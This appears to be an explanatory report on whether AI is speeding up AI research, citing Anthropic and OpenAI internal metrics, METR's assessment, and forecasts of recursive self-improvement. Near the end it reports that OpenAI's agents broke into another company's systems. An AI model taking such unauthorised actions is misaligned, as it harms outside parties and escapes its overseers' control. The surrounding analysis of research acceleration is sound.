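| Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | 2.7 times | 1.26 times |
| Time with a fixed human workforce, relative to the last | 2.7 times | 1.26 times |
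| Time when AI does the research, relative to the last | 1.35 times | 0.63 times |
| Days for the first five doublings by AI | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

Human research productivity falls in both cases, because each doubling takes a fixed team longer than the one before. When AI does the research, the workforce doubles along with efficiency, so the next doubling takes half as long as it would with a fixed team. This makes progress accelerate when r is 3 but not when r is 0.7.

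Falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. Acceleration depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the work gets harder. Chip researchers became 18 times less productive even though r for chips was about 5. Progress stayed steady because better chips didn't add to the engineering workforce, so companies had to hire more people.

Progress could be fast even with an r below 1. With an r of 0.7, efficiency would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months, although each doubling would take longer than the last.

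## What AI companies and outside observers measure inside AI research

In 2026, AI does some AI research, while most calculations about runaway progress assume it does all of it. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish figures on how much it does. The largest figures are for single tasks, and the effect on overall progress is much smaller and harder to measure.

### Code and experiments

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*, which the company published that June. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines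 of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise means the proportions have changed. Researchers may now use code in place of other work, for example by trying an idea instead of thinking it through, or they may be testing many more ideas and finding good ones about as often as before.

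Some of the additional code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were a benefit, but that doesn't mean the company's research advanced by four years.

Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible, while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic warns against treating it as a speedup of real training. The results do show how quickly the models improved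 at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

A more open-ended project tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, so part of the gain may have been specific to the test.

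Choosing what to try next is closer to the judgement that Agrawal and colleagues expect people to keep. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model in April 2026. But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Nobody carried out the suggestions, so we don't know how many would have worked.

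### How much work people delegate

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

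Claude led 26 percent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. (A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting figure as 1 percent in March.) Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. A model could misjudge how much a person contributed, especially if the person's best idea came up in an unrecorded conversation.

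The share also doesn't measure how many people AI has replaced. Suppose a team still does all of its usual 100 tasks, and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Claude then leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, without having taken over any of the usual ones.

That month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

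Over six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so the record can't be attributed to AI assistance alone.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's data. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. If one failure stopped the work, an agent with that success rate would finish a chain of twenty such tasks about 5 percent of the time. Naam estimates that the agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas in METR's tests Claude Mythos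 Preview reached it on three-hour tasks.

Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. METR's tasks have to make sense to a system that has never seen the company's code, while a request from a colleague often leaves out important information. A researcher may also interrupt an agent because she has changed her mind, not because the agent has failed. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark results exaggerate how easily researchers can hand over their ordinary work, but the true gap may be smaller than twelvefold.

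### Why a steady index settles little

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (37, according to Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) into its Capabilities Index to measure overall progress. The best score began to rise nearly twice as fast in early 2024 and has risen at a fairly steady rate since. Matheus Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, notes that this speedup came at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. He suspects that companies had found new training methods and were scaling them up from a very low level, which can't continue indefinitely.

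Between 2024 and the middle of 2026, Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, but the public index showed no clear second speedup. AI research seems to be following the precedent of past research tools, and Naam gives this as one reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is near.

But like Bloom and colleagues' figures, the index shows only a net result, and staff and computing power have grown much faster in AI research than in most fields. Suppose this growth alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, yet the pace stayed the same. If the problems became 1.5 times as hard, AI contributed nothing, but if they became three times as hard, progress must have been twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

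The index's scale adds to the difficulty. By Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam cites, each five-point rise corresponds to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete in METR's tests. A steady rise in points would therefore mean exponential growth in task length.

According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress took more research spending than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

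Naam estimates that the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts the feedback at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold, so the loop would eventually add only 11 to 25 percent to any initial gain. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they found it was getting stronger. Neither estimate rules out a large benefit from AI today, because an assistant can make research much faster even if the next, slightly better assistant makes it only slightly faster still.

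Anthropic reported that month, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI. It did put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the card, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

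Public indexes leave out models that a company has finished but not released. METR included some of these in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing.

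The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors influenced the speedup in late 2025.

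We can use that guess to estimate roughly how much AI sped up research. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI caused 80 percent of the rise, other factors alone would have raised it to about 1.2. The additional help from AI made research about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been otherwise. That fits the system card's estimate and falls short of a doubling caused by AI alone.

METR's estimate depends heavily on how the scores are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests the drop may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so that part of the rise since then isn't real progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make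 Anthropic's scores the better guide. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, writing that revealing what is speeding up the company's research would harm it commercially and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research but said it is "hard to say exactly how much."

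The most important redactions for the precedent argument concern bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. Anthropic had reported in June that human code review had become a bottleneck and that its staff had far more ideas than they could pursue. Anthropic may have dealt with those problems since, or METR may not consider them serious enough to stop the acceleration.

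Employees' estimates of their own productivity are far higher than any measure of progress. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the autumn, people using Anthropic's best internal model told METR they were on average about twelve times as productive. Both groups probably overestimated their gains, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

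Even if the twelvefold figure were right, it could be consistent with a pace of 1.9. By Amdahl's law, doing about half of the work twelve times as fast speeds up the whole 1.9 times. The other half would include waiting for experiments, and help with writing code does not shorten a training run that already uses every available processor.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report on the risks of its models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

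### Two readings and what they predict

On one reading, the old pattern is repeating with a stronger tool. Coding and well-defined experiments now take little human effort, so computing power and the tasks still left to people limit the pace of research. The speedup at Anthropic would then be a level effect that lasts while the company hands over the work that is easiest to hand over. Data could become another limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out that AI can generate its own training material most easily where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and that most other work is hard to check this way.

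If this is right, code output and employees' estimates of their own productivity should keep rising through 2028, while the pace of progress stays near twice the old rate or falls. Claude might lead at least half of Anthropic's research, but people would still choose the problems and step in when longer tasks go wrong. Companies would keep competing for experienced researchers because those researchers would still be scarce.

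The other reading is that AI has started to replace researchers, and the figures are small because this is just beginning. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem within about three years, and he expects a similar jump in AI's ability to improve itself, as Noahpinion recounts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or higher, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

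On this view, some of Anthropic's work should reach AL5 within the two years, and people should intervene less often even in tasks that take days. The pace should also keep rising. If it doubled by late 2027 and again by late 2028, it would be nearly eight times the rate of 2024 and early 2025. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, lower than the AI Futures Project's forecast. Given METR's wide margins of error, a pace four times the old rate would stand out, but one two and a half times the old rate would not.

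Deliberate slowdowns could distort the comparison. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into another company's systems. When it restricted work on its most capable model in August, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, so total use in the affected work hardly fell. If companies slow down further for safety reasons, a flat index in 2027 could result from that choice rather than from a bottleneck. The share of long research tasks that agents finish without help would then be a better guide than the index, because pausing training doesn't change what existing models can do.
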